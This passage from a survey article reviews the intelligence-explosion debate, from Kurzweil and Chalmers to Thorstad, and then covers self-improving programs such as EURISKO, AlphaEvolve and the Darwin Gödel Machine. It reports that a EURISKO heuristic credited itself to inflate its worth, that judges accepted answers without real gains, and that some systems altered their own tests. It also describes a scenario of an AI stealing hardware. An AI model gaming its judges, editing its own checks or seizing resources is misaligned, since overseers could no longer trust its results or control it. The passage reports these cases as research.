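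Modis also argued that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential. He expected change to follow a logistic curve, a type of S-curve, and to slow after its midpoint. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", where growth becomes explosive. Modis replied that a logistic process at its knee has only about a hundredfold growth left. An exponential has no real knee, because the place where it seems to turn upwards depends on the scale of the chart. Kurzweil accepted that particular technologies follow S-curves but denied that the whole series must follow one. Both views are hard to test early on, when logistic and exponential curves look almost the same.

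### The complexity brake

In 2011 the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *Technology Review* that the singularity would not arrive by 2045. According to the AI Impacts summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they start from the premise that the singularity needs software as well as hardware. Researchers could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, by duplicating brains, or by building something equivalent from scratch. A detailed understanding by 2045 would require science to speed up massively.

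Allen and Greaves expected the opposite, because of what they called the complexity brake. In a passage Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they observe that studying natural systems more deeply typically requires more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. They thought the brain was an especially hard case because evolution has shaped each of its structures for a particular job, whereas a computer contains billions of identical transistors.

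In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), he complained that Allen appeared not to have read the 2005 book and had cited only the 2001 essay. He had already answered this kind of objection more substantially, arguing that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, repeats a basic pattern-recognition module about a billion times, with massive redundancy in the connections, so its design is simpler than its size suggests. The biologist PZ Myers responded in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010) that the cortex does repeat similar elements, but that each neuron is unique in ways that matter and that the genome does not specify. If Myers is right, the genome, however short, lacks much of the information engineers would need to build a working brain.

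Engineers then made rapid progress without settling this dispute. They trained large neural networks on text, which is closest to the third option, building something from scratch. The complexity brake may therefore be right about brain science and still not slow AI. Kurzweil's essay had mentioned neural networks that learn by reading, but called reverse engineering the brain "the most compelling scenario" for producing the software.

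### More researchers for the same growth

Economists have measured a similar brake on progress in computer chips. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the growth in chip density with research effort, which they estimated by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. Density kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity had fallen by almost 7% a year.

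In Kurzweil's model, the growth rate rises in proportion to the resources devoted to computing. An eighteenfold increase in those resources should have made chip density grow far faster, but it only kept the growth rate steady. Kurzweil can partly reply that rising investment is already one of the law's two feedback loops. That would explain why Moore's law lasted, but it makes the trend depend on a research workforce that cannot keep multiplying at this rate. If machines took over from human researchers, as Solomonoff and Moravec imagined, the forecast would depend on how well machines do research, which the historical trend in computing cannot show.

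### Nordhaus's economic tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of acceleration in the wider economy in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). In his model, growth accelerates if cheap computing can easily replace other goods and other inputs to production. Otherwise, the parts of the economy that computers improve least come to account for most spending and slow growth.

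His tests gave mixed but mostly negative results:

- **Consumer demand.** Spending should shift towards the goods whose prices fall fastest. Nordhaus did not find enough of a shift.
- **Productivity growth.** This should accelerate, but it had not.
- **Capital compared with output.** The ratio should rise faster and faster, but it had not.
- **Capital's share of income.** This should rise as machines replace labour, and it had risen.
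- **Information technology's share of capital.** This should also rise, and it had.

Even the favourable trends would need roughly another century to reach Kurzweil's threshold. He has long argued that official statistics undercount improvements in quality, which is plausible for computers. But the undercounting would have to keep getting worse to hide an acceleration.

These tests are more damaging to Kurzweil than to Good. Kurzweil predicts a smooth trend that should be visible decades ahead. In a model like Solomonoff's, most of the growth comes in the last few months, so ordinary economic statistics might give little warning. Nordhaus's data also predate the spread of generative AI.

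### How the forecasts turned out

Kurzweil's 2001 essay gives a formula for computing power per dollar, fitted to twentieth-century data. The formula implies growth of about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023, with computing power per dollar doubling every 11 months by 2023. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil reports growth of about 11,200-fold since 2005 and a doubling time of 16 months. The formula therefore overestimated the growth by a factor of about 20.

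The shortfall matters because acceleration is what distinguishes the formula from ordinary exponential growth. In 2001 Kurzweil stressed that his data curved upwards even on a logarithmic scale, where ordinary exponential growth makes a straight line. In 2024 he described the trend as roughly straight on such a scale. His newer figures also imply an average doubling time of about 20 months between 1959 and 2005. So the doubling time has shortened a little, but under the formula it should have fallen from about two years in 1959 to less than one in 2023.

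Several other forecasts in the 2001 essay had dates.

| Forecast | Date given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer reaches his estimate of the brain's computing power, 20 million billion calculations a second | 2010 | China's Tianhe-2 exceeded it in the TOP500 ranking of June 2013 |
| Computers read and understand text on their own | 2010s | Roughly right: language models became widely capable in the early 2020s |
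| Moore's law ends and other hardware takes over | By 2019 | In 2024 Kurzweil still expected transistors to reach their limits in the future |
| Tiny robots can scan the brain from inside | By 2030 | Not yet due |

Kurzweil kept both of his main dates in the 2024 book. By 2029 he expects an AI to pass a demanding Turing test, meaning that judges who question it and people by text cannot tell which is which. He has a bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules he considers much harder than other versions. By 2045 he still expects people to merge with AI, now by connecting the upper layers of the brain to the cloud. But he describes the gain as "many millions-fold", well below his earlier figure of a billion.

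Kurzweil's 2029 date looks much less eccentric than it once did. He cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts expected human-level machine intelligence around 2060. By May 2022 the consensus forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, matched his date, and it later moved as early as 2026. In July 2026 Metaculus forecast "weakly general" AI for August 2028 and the first general AI system for October 2032. Kurzweil deserves credit for keeping his date when most specialists thought it far too early, though agreement with it cannot show that it is right.

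Kurzweil may be right about the date but wrong about the mechanism. On his figures, computing power per dollar has grown about 1.7-fold a year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so most of that growth must have come from bigger budgets and longer runs. The hardware still uses transistors, and the software came from training on data without a detailed map of the brain. Even if the 2029 forecast comes true, the 2045 forecast will remain largely untested, because merging people with machines requires the kind of progress in brain science that Allen and Greaves expected to be slow.

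## Philosophers and critics examine the argument, 2001 to 2024

Kurzweil based his forecast on trends, so critics could test it against data. Good's feedback loop was harder to test, because no machine had yet taken over the design of its successors. From 2001, AI theorists and philosophers argued mainly about what the loop would need to start and how long it could keep going.

### Seed AI and returns on thinking

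In 2001 Yudkowsky described a "seed AI", a program designed to understand, change and improve its own code. It would need enough programming skill and understanding of its own design to make changes that helped it find further changes, but it could start out without matching people at everything. Ord credits the term "recursive self-improvement" to Yudkowsky's writing of that year. Most software that works on itself falls short of this. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, can process its own code to produce a faster version of itself, but that version uses the same methods, so repeating the process brings no further gain.

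Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky from this period calling "reaching the Singularity as fast as possible" the interim meaning of life. By 2013, Yudkowsky thought that whether an AI's rise to great power was good or bad would depend strictly on its goals, and he wanted a more exact account of how that rise would work.

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treated the problem as one of investment. An AI can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, each of which lets it think more. The crucial quantity is the return on each round of investment. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first controlled nuclear chain reaction, which the physicist Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in December 1942. Physicists write *k* for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction grows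 if *k* is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1.

In Fermi's pile *k* was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. Without them, at the same *k*, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The pile shows that the speed of a chain reaction depends on how long each round takes as well as on the return, though Yudkowsky did not offer it as an argument by analogy. Fermi could calculate beforehand when his pile would become self-sustaining, but nobody knows enough about thinking to do that for an AI.

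Yudkowsky described three possibilities. In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1 because each further gain requires exponentially more work. If ability equals the natural logarithm of the work behind it, for example, 1,000 units of work give an ability of 6.908. Adding that ability to the work raises the result only to 6.915, where it stays. Millions of machines as clever as von Neumann would then achieve little more than one such machine, because the easy discoveries would be gone. In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, and AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy.

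In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1 and each round is short. An AI rewrites its software, or buys or steals more hardware, long before anyone could build a new chip factory. Yudkowsky took this seriously mainly because people have never been able to use the gains from farming, science or computing to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons. An AI could make equivalent improvements to itself, so he expected its growth to be much faster than anything in human history.

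### One project or a whole economy

Yudkowsky tentatively attributed the combustion view to Hanson, his opponent in a long debate on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. Both men expected machine intelligence to speed up growth enormously. Yudkowsky thought that one project might improve its AI so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". Hanson expected many organisations to improve their machines together, trading and copying one another's advances.

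Hanson's best historical analogy was the arrival of farming and then of industry. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Each change was abrupt by earlier standards, and another like it could cut the doubling time to weeks or months. Yet no single tribe or town used farming or industry to take over the world. Britain industrialised first and gained much power, but other countries copied its machines within decades.

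Yudkowsky preferred to argue from human evolution. In 2013 he wrote that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so evolution did not need exponentially more effort to produce large gains in thinking. He admitted that this was a drastic oversimplification. The comparison with chimpanzees also supports his view that the gains may go to one party, because chimpanzee brains resemble human brains in many ways, but chimpanzees got no share of the growth that followed.

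Which analogy fits better seems to depend on how easily rivals can copy an advance. A farmer could copy a neighbour's plough, but a chimpanzee could not copy language. Software is very easy to copy for anyone who can get it, but its owner may keep it secret. Hanson also thought that capable machines would need a great deal of accumulated knowledge, which no small team could produce alone, while Yudkowsky put more weight on a few insights into the design of minds. Hanson's view on this has held up better so far. Several companies have built similar leading systems with similar methods, and trained them on enormous amounts of human writing. But none of them has yet had the fully automatic loop that Yudkowsky was discussing.

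### Chalmers's argument in premises

Chalmers put Good's reasoning into numbered steps in 2010 so that opponents would have to say which step they rejected. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence.

1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. Once they have built AI, AI+ will follow within decades.
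3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. Therefore, AI++ will also arrive within centuries.

The timing is cautious, since many advocates expect the first step within decades. Each step also assumes that there is no "defeater", which is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or unwillingness. Chalmers does not count every possible obstacle as a defeater. If he did, the argument would only be that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it.

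Chalmers gave two main reasons to expect human-level AI. The brain appears to be a machine, and people will probably learn to simulate it. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who can plan ahead should manage it faster. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

The step to AI+ depends on an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at sex does not produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation has a similar drawback, since a more accurate simulation of an average brain would still have only average intelligence. Machine learning seems extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train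 the system for longer.

The argument depends most on the step from AI+ to AI++. One can accept that machines will match people, and even surpass them slightly, without accepting that they will go on to superintelligence. Chalmers bases this step on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10% more intelligent than its designer could then build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. If superintelligence means a hundredfold increase, reaching it takes 49 generations at this rate, so the thesis needs to hold over many generations but not indefinitely.

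Chalmers supports it by comparing Turing with an average person. He suggests that a fairly small advantage in design ability allowed Turing to produce a computer, where the average person would have produced nothing important. Thorstad has two good replies. First, Turing worked when computing was new and easy discoveries remained, so his success is weak evidence about the fortieth round of improvement. Second, many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, so the example does not connect design ability with intelligence.

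Chalmers can avoid the second problem with another version of the argument, which doesn't mention intelligence. It requires an ability, such as programming, that helps a system create successors with more of the same ability. That ability must also bring others that people care about, such as doing science. This version is more convincing, but it allows a rather narrow explosion, in which machines become superb programmers without becoming wise or good at politics.

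Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles into three groups:

- **Structural obstacles.** Human intelligence may be near the upper limit, people may be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or returns may diminish.
- **Correlation obstacles.** The ability that explodes may not bring other important abilities with it.
- **Manifestation obstacles.** People or machines may be able to continue but fail to do so because of disasters, scarce resources, unwillingness or deliberate prevention.

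He considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but thought the most likely reason for an explosion not to happen was a lack of motivation or active prevention. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States would not try to prevent an explosion, because a foreign power might then produce one first.

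### Bostrom's formula

Chalmers's steps say little about speed. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a simple formula for it:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one unit of intelligence. The formula is close to a definition, so the dispute is about how the two quantities change as the system improves.

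Suppose a system starts with an ability of 1. An outside team supplies one unit of effort throughout, and the system adds effort equal to its own ability. The table shows how long the system takes to improve under three assumptions about recalcitrance, all with the same starting speed.

| Recalcitrance | Ability doubles | Tenfold | Thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls in inverse proportion to ability | 7.5 months | 15.5 months | just under 18 months |
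| Stays constant | 10.5 months | 3.7 years | 13.4 years |
| Rises in proportion to ability | 15.4 months | 15.8 years | about 2,150 years |

The top row matches Bostrom's own example, which reaches infinity at 18 months. Every row uses the same rule for effort, but the time needed for a thousandfold gain ranges from a year and a half to more than two millennia. An observer would have little early warning of this difference, because after six months ability has risen by 70%, 52% or 42%.

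If recalcitrance falls only in inverse proportion to the logarithm of ability, and the system supplies all the effort, ability follows one of the growth laws that Ord analyses. It grows faster than exponentially but never reaches infinity. So even recalcitrance that keeps falling does not guarantee Bostrom's result.

The shape of growth also matters for the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Ord argues that self-improvement could favour a single winner by widening the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. Under the assumptions of the table's top row, a project three months ahead has a system about 1.3 times as capable as its rival's when the rival starts. Half a month before the leader's capability reaches infinity in the model, the leader's system is more than seven times as capable as the rival's. If both projects grew exponentially at the same rate, the ratio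 would stay constant.

Bostrom cited the history of computing to defend the claim that recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system, falls. He reasoned that if machines had doubled in capacity every 18 months under constant effort, each unit of improvement must have become easier. Thorstad objected that the effort was not constant, pointing to the eighteenfold rise in chip research that Bloom and colleagues measured.

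That figure weakens the formula less than Thorstad suggests. Over the same period, a doubling every two years would have multiplied the number of transistors on a chip about three-million-fold. By the end, each doubling took eighteen times as much effort but added about three million times as many transistors, so the effort per added transistor fell more than 150,000-fold. If a machine's research effort rose in proportion to its transistor count, Bostrom's formula would still give growth towards infinity.

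But that condition is hard to believe. Thorstad points out that the best circuits went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Bostrom's case therefore depends on how much better at research a machine becomes when its hardware or software improves, which the history of chips does not show.

### Walsh's objections

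*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh 2016, published in *AI Magazine* in 2017) makes six arguments against a runaway rise in machine intelligence. Walsh expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but he doubted that they would then redesign themselves so well that their intelligence grew exponentially. He also noted that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it. Chalmers had addressed this problem by requiring a scale that fits ordinary judgements of what counts as far greater intelligence.

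Walsh's best-known argument is that speeding up a dog's brain would not teach it to play chess, so faster computers need not be more intelligent. He used the example to argue that the future might be fairly ordinary, though Vinge had used a similar one to argue that it would be strange. But Chalmers had already suggested in 2010 that simulated human brains on faster hardware might create more intelligent machines much sooner. A simulated human researcher running a thousand times faster would still have human ideas, but could do a thousand years of thinking in one year. Walsh is right that speed and intelligence differ, but once a machine can do useful research, speed alone could make progress much faster.

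He also thought that singularity writers exaggerate the importance of the human level, as though something special must happen when machines reach it. Human skill at AI research does matter, rather than overall human ability, because people currently design AI systems and a machine that equals them at this work can add to their effort or replace them.

Walsh also objects that being good at a task differs from being good at improving one's ability to do it. A chess program can beat every human player and still be unable to write a better chess program. Chalmers's version of the argument that doesn't rely on the concept of intelligence already allows for this, because the ability that has to grow is the ability to create better systems. But the objection does count against people who treat high scores on ordinary tasks as evidence that a loop of self-improvement has begun.

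Walsh's remaining arguments concern diminishing returns, limits to intelligence and computational complexity. For some problems, each item added doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more items in the same time. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replied in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) that most of these limits apply only to current models of computing. A more practical reply is that designers rarely need perfect solutions. Engineers already use approximate methods to design chips, and a better approximation may be very useful.

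Yampolskiy acknowledged that he had earlier made almost the same arguments as Walsh. He later came to think them weaker, partly because software does not need to sleep and people can copy it and edit its code. These advantages would help a machine do more research, but they do not show that each advance makes the next one easier.

### Chollet on intelligence and its environment

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued against the idea of a lone seed AI in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He claimed that intelligence always depends on a particular body, environment and culture. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive long, and a child who grew up without human company would not become a scientist. He added that people with exceptionally high IQs do not usually achieve exceptional things, because their circumstances limit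 them as much as their brains do.

In Chollet's view, most human problem-solving ability lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. Civilisation has therefore been improving its own intelligence for a long time without an intelligence explosion. The number of researchers has grown exponentially, he argued, but scientific progress has been roughly linear. To become much more intelligent, an AI would have to improve its whole environment, which no single mind can do.

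Yudkowsky replied the following month that the world is orderly, so a mind can learn skills in one setting and apply them in very different ones. Human brains evolved for life on the savannah, yet people landed on the Moon. A rich environment is not enough by itself, since a chimpanzee raised in a human home does not grow up to do physics. He argued that because brains and circumstances both matter, a much better brain in the same circumstances could still achieve much more.

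Chollet's argument is more persuasive against an AI alone in a basement than against a self-improvement loop that runs through a research organisation, which already has computers, tools, records and the knowledge of many people. Thousands of AI systems working there would share discoveries and become part of one another's environment. His account of civilisation therefore makes Hanson's kind of growth look more plausible than Yudkowsky's, but it does not rule out rapid growth. Chollet later proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, which makes it possible to compare systems across many tasks.

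### Thorstad on the growth assumption

Thorstad's paper is the most systematic attack on the idea. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful concept and that machines may approach the human level, but he denies that anyone has given good reasons to expect accelerating growth to continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that the prediction of such growth is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence.

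He also thinks machines, like people, would have increasing difficulty finding new ideas. He compares this to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and even a better angler then has fewer of them left to catch. His examples include medicine, where a billion dollars of research produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. One cause of the slowdown is the difficulty of mastering a large body of knowledge, and he accepts that machines would have less trouble with this than people do.

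A related objection is that bottlenecks could limit acceleration. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous but the last tenth cannot speed up, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. Building factories, mining materials and generating energy could all be bottlenecks. Yudkowsky had argued in 2013 that an AI, unlike a heap of uranium bricks, would look for ways around an obstacle. For example, better algorithms can get the same result from less data or computing power. Such workarounds make a single fixed obstacle less likely in software, but they do not speed up factory construction.

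Thorstad's most direct evidence comes from a 2022 study by Neil Thompson and colleagues. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If AI research works the same way, a self-improving system would need ever larger increases in computing power to keep improving at a steady pace.

The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and the researcher Tom Davidson responded in *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025). In a discussion of the paper, Kirk-Giannini argued that a laboratory with more computing power would divide it among different problems, since it could run more copies of an automated researcher and give each its own problem. He imagined copying a talented engineer named Ava. Her copies would start with the same ideas but could retrain, while a company that hired more people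 would gradually run out of good candidates. He therefore expected total research effort to rise roughly in proportion to the number of copies.

His critic in the discussion agreed that a few copies of Ava might work that way. But the critic argued that a large company staffed entirely by Avas would share her blind spots, and that science often advances through disagreement between people who think differently. This seems right for exact copies. Developers could vary their systems' training to reduce the problem, though it is unclear by how much. Kirk-Giannini's reply does show that a whole laboratory's output can improve faster than performance on a single task.

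He and Davidson also separate a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, which they argue is almost as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. Thorstad notes that intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. He considers this too slow for an intelligence explosion, but most people would still find it alarming. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly bring changes that matter for safety within a short time.

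### Which objections rule out an explosion

The critics' arguments would have quite different consequences if they were correct.

| Objection | What follows if it is correct |
|---|---|
| People cannot build machines better than themselves at design | No explosion begins |
| People or machines choose not to continue | No explosion, even if one is possible |
| Returns diminish steeply from the start | Ability soon levels off |
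| Returns diminish gradually | The explosion may be large, but it ends |
| Some steps cannot speed up | Progress has a maximum speed |
| Physical laws limit computation | Ability has a maximum level, perhaps far above the human one |
| Intelligence depends on its environment | A lone AI cannot explode, but a society of them might |
| Advances spread through the economy | Growth may be very fast, but no single project wins |
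| Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence | Confidence should be low, but nothing is impossible |

The effect of diminishing returns depends on how quickly each gain shrinks. In Chalmers's example, gains that start at 10% and halve each time add up to only about 21%. If each gain is instead 95% of the previous one, ability levels off at about seven times its starting value. At 98%, it levels off at about 130 times, which is more than the hundredfold increase used as an example of superintelligence. Returns diminish in all three cases, so showing that ideas get harder to find is not enough to rule out an intelligence explosion.

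## Programs that improve themselves, 1981 to 2026

Thorstad and his critics disagreed about how fast returns would diminish in a machine that nobody had built. But programmers have been building limited self-improving programs for more than forty years. These programs can be compared by what they may change and by what determines whether a change is an improvement.

Some programs change only their answer to the current question. Others change the instructions or notes they will use next time, or their weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts in a neural network. A program may also rewrite its scaffolding, the ordinary code that gives a language model its tools and controls what it does next. The deepest change would be to the training method that produces the weights.

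A poor judge can ruin any of these loops. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang report that when language models criticise and rewrite their own answers, the gains stop after a few rounds, and that without outside feedback their reasoning often gets worse. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, describe a model whose judge accepted more and more of its answers while their real accuracy stayed the same. In a robotics study they cite, one change after another passed the system's tests, but the robot never completed its task. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that a loop can improve a system only to the extent that its judge can substitute for human judgement.

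### EURISKO's rules about rules

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO to fix a weakness in AM, his earlier program for exploring mathematics. AM used a fixed set of heuristics, or rules of thumb, and made few new discoveries once it reached areas where those heuristics no longer helped. EURISKO stored heuristics in the same form as the concepts they worked on, so one heuristic could edit another or itself.

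In 1981 Lenat entered EURISKO in a national tournament of *Traveller*, a science-fiction war game in which players design fleets on a fixed budget. EURISKO tested designs in simulated battles and settled on a large fleet of slow, heavily armoured ships, which won. It won again in 1982 after the game's rules were changed. Lenat claimed about 60% of the credit for himself, because he had reviewed the results of each long run and thrown out any of the program's rules he thought unsound.

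The simulated battles tested fleets well, but EURISKO had no comparable test for heuristics. It gave each one a numerical "worth", which other heuristics could change. One new heuristic quickly reached nearly the highest possible worth. Lenat found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable discovery.

EURISKO eventually stalled. Lenat and his colleague John Seely Brown argued in 1984 that AM had benefited from the programming language Lisp, in which a small change to a short mathematical definition often produced another meaningful one. Heuristics needed more code, and small changes to them mostly produced nonsense. Yudkowsky later observed that EURISKO's self-improvements had not led to enough further ones, so *k* was below 1 in his chain-reaction terms. Lenat decided that the program lacked common sense, and in 1984 he started Cyc, a project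 to write down everyday knowledge by hand.

### The Gödel machine and the need for proof

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for improvements. It may make a change only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility, a measure of how well it achieves its goals. To make such proofs possible, its designers would have to give it axioms describing its hardware, code and surroundings.

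The proof must show that rewriting now is better than continuing to search for another rewrite. This keeps the machine from accepting a small gain that would block a larger one. If the axioms are true, no accepted change can make the machine worse by its own measure, and it would have rejected EURISKO's self-promoting heuristic.

But few useful changes come with such a proof. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent, a language model that can read, write and run code. A tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another, and nobody can derive the effect from axioms. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang prove that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary modification is an improvement. A Gödel machine could still prove that a shorter calculation always gives the same answer as a longer one, but it would have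 to pass up most of the changes that engineers make by trial and error. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that a feasible implementation remained out of reach until powerful language-model agents arrived. Those agents replaced the proofs with tests.

### AlphaZero's fixed learning rule

AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without studying human games. A neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. A search procedure uses the network to look ahead and usually finds better moves than the network alone. AlphaZero plays games against itself this way, then trains the network to predict the moves the search chose and the final result. The improved network makes the next search stronger.

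AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then a leading chess program, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. Training changes only its weights, and the rules of the game determine the result of each game. Its progress helps it learn, because stronger play produces better training games. But DeepMind's researchers wrote the learning rule and the search procedure, which stayed the same throughout. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess without becoming any better at designing chess programs, which illustrates Walsh's objection.

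### AlphaEvolve speeds up its own model's training

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, applies a similar search to computer code. It works as follows:

1. Engineers provide a working program, mark the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and write a second program that scores the results.
2. AlphaEvolve puts some earlier versions and their scores into a prompt.
3. Google's Gemini language models propose changes to the code.
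4. The scoring program runs each new version.
5. The best and most varied versions go into a database, from which AlphaEvolve draws the next prompts.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method, based on an algorithm from 1969, needed 49. AlphaEvolve was also tested on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

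Some of the gains helped to train the AI models that AlphaEvolve uses. AlphaEvolve made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. It also found a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres. The feedback loop is real but weak. If every round saved another 1%, halving the training time would take 69 rounds, and Google DeepMind said each round took months. People still chose the problems, wrote the scoring programs and decided which results to use.

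### The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own tools

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues published the same month, applies the search to the agent that carries it out. It starts with a simple coding agent made up of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools, for running commands and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies records of its test performance, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code.

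The new agent first attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts 50 more, even if it does worse than its parent. The strongest agents attempt 200. Keeping weaker agents helped, because the best agent's lineage included two temporary drops in score. Agents learned to view and edit parts of a file instead of the whole, and to make several attempts at a task before choosing the best.

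The researchers used two collections of tasks: SWE-bench, in which agents try to fix problems in real Python software, and Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

| Test | Starting agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, after a search on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, after a search on Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, after a search on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
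| SWE-bench, after a search on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet substituted | 19.0% | 59.5% |

Some of the first gain could be luck, since the best of 80 noisy scores will usually be too high. Chen and colleagues give a formula for the gain that would appear even if a loop's changes did nothing. For 80 agents with a true success rate of 20% and independent errors, the formula gives an apparent gain of about 13 points on a 60-task test. The actual gain was 30 points, and the SWE-bench agent also did well on Polyglot, which was not used to select it. The Polyglot agent improved much less on SWE-bench, so some of what it learned was probably specific to its own tests.

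The researchers also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. Its gains soon tapered off, while the self-modifying version kept improving. This suggests that better coding agents were also better at modifying coding agents. People still supplied the tests, the rules for choosing parents, and the language model, whose weights never changed. A run took about two weeks. The researchers left retraining the language model for future work because it would be expensive.

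### Agents that change the improver or the judge

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small automated research loop. An AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the model gets better at predicting text it has not seen. In about two days the agent tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. On a larger model, these changes cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, autoresearch changes how a model is trained, but that model is not the one doing the research. The agent itself does not improve, and Karpathy chose its instructions, time limit and measure of success.

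Several other systems can change how they look for improvements. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine by putting the agent that does the tasks and the agent that writes modifications into one editable program, so the modifying agent can rewrite itself. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure based on an agent's descendants. This comes closer than test scores to measuring the ability to improve, because an agent may do well on tests and still make poor changes to itself.

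The Red Queen Gödel Machine also replaces its judges as its agents improve. That could help if old tests become too easy, but scores may rise only because the new judge is more lenient. Its designers therefore check new judges against fixed answers or human labels. Chen and colleagues found 14 studies in which a system changed its own judge or tests, and eight reported no fixed outside standard for those changes.

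Developers often use another language model as the judge when a task has no clear right answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) warns that a system optimized hard enough for such a judge's approval will find the judge's weaknesses. The paper describes six rounds of revisions to one judge's instructions. Four rounds of changes to the criteria brought no progress, and the only gain came from fixing the order in which the judge had to write its answer. The paper recommends using a language model as an adviser and letting mechanical checks overrule it.

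This helps explain where self-improvement has advanced fastest. According to *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), more than two-thirds of surveyed systems work towards a target that a machine can check. Across 22 domains, whether a machine could check the work mattered more than how good models already were at it. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) writes that training rewards leading models for automatically verifiable answers in mathematics and programming. He doubts that the resulting gains extend to other abilities that self-improvement needs, such as recognising that a line of research has failed.

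### How training on one's own output loses rare cases

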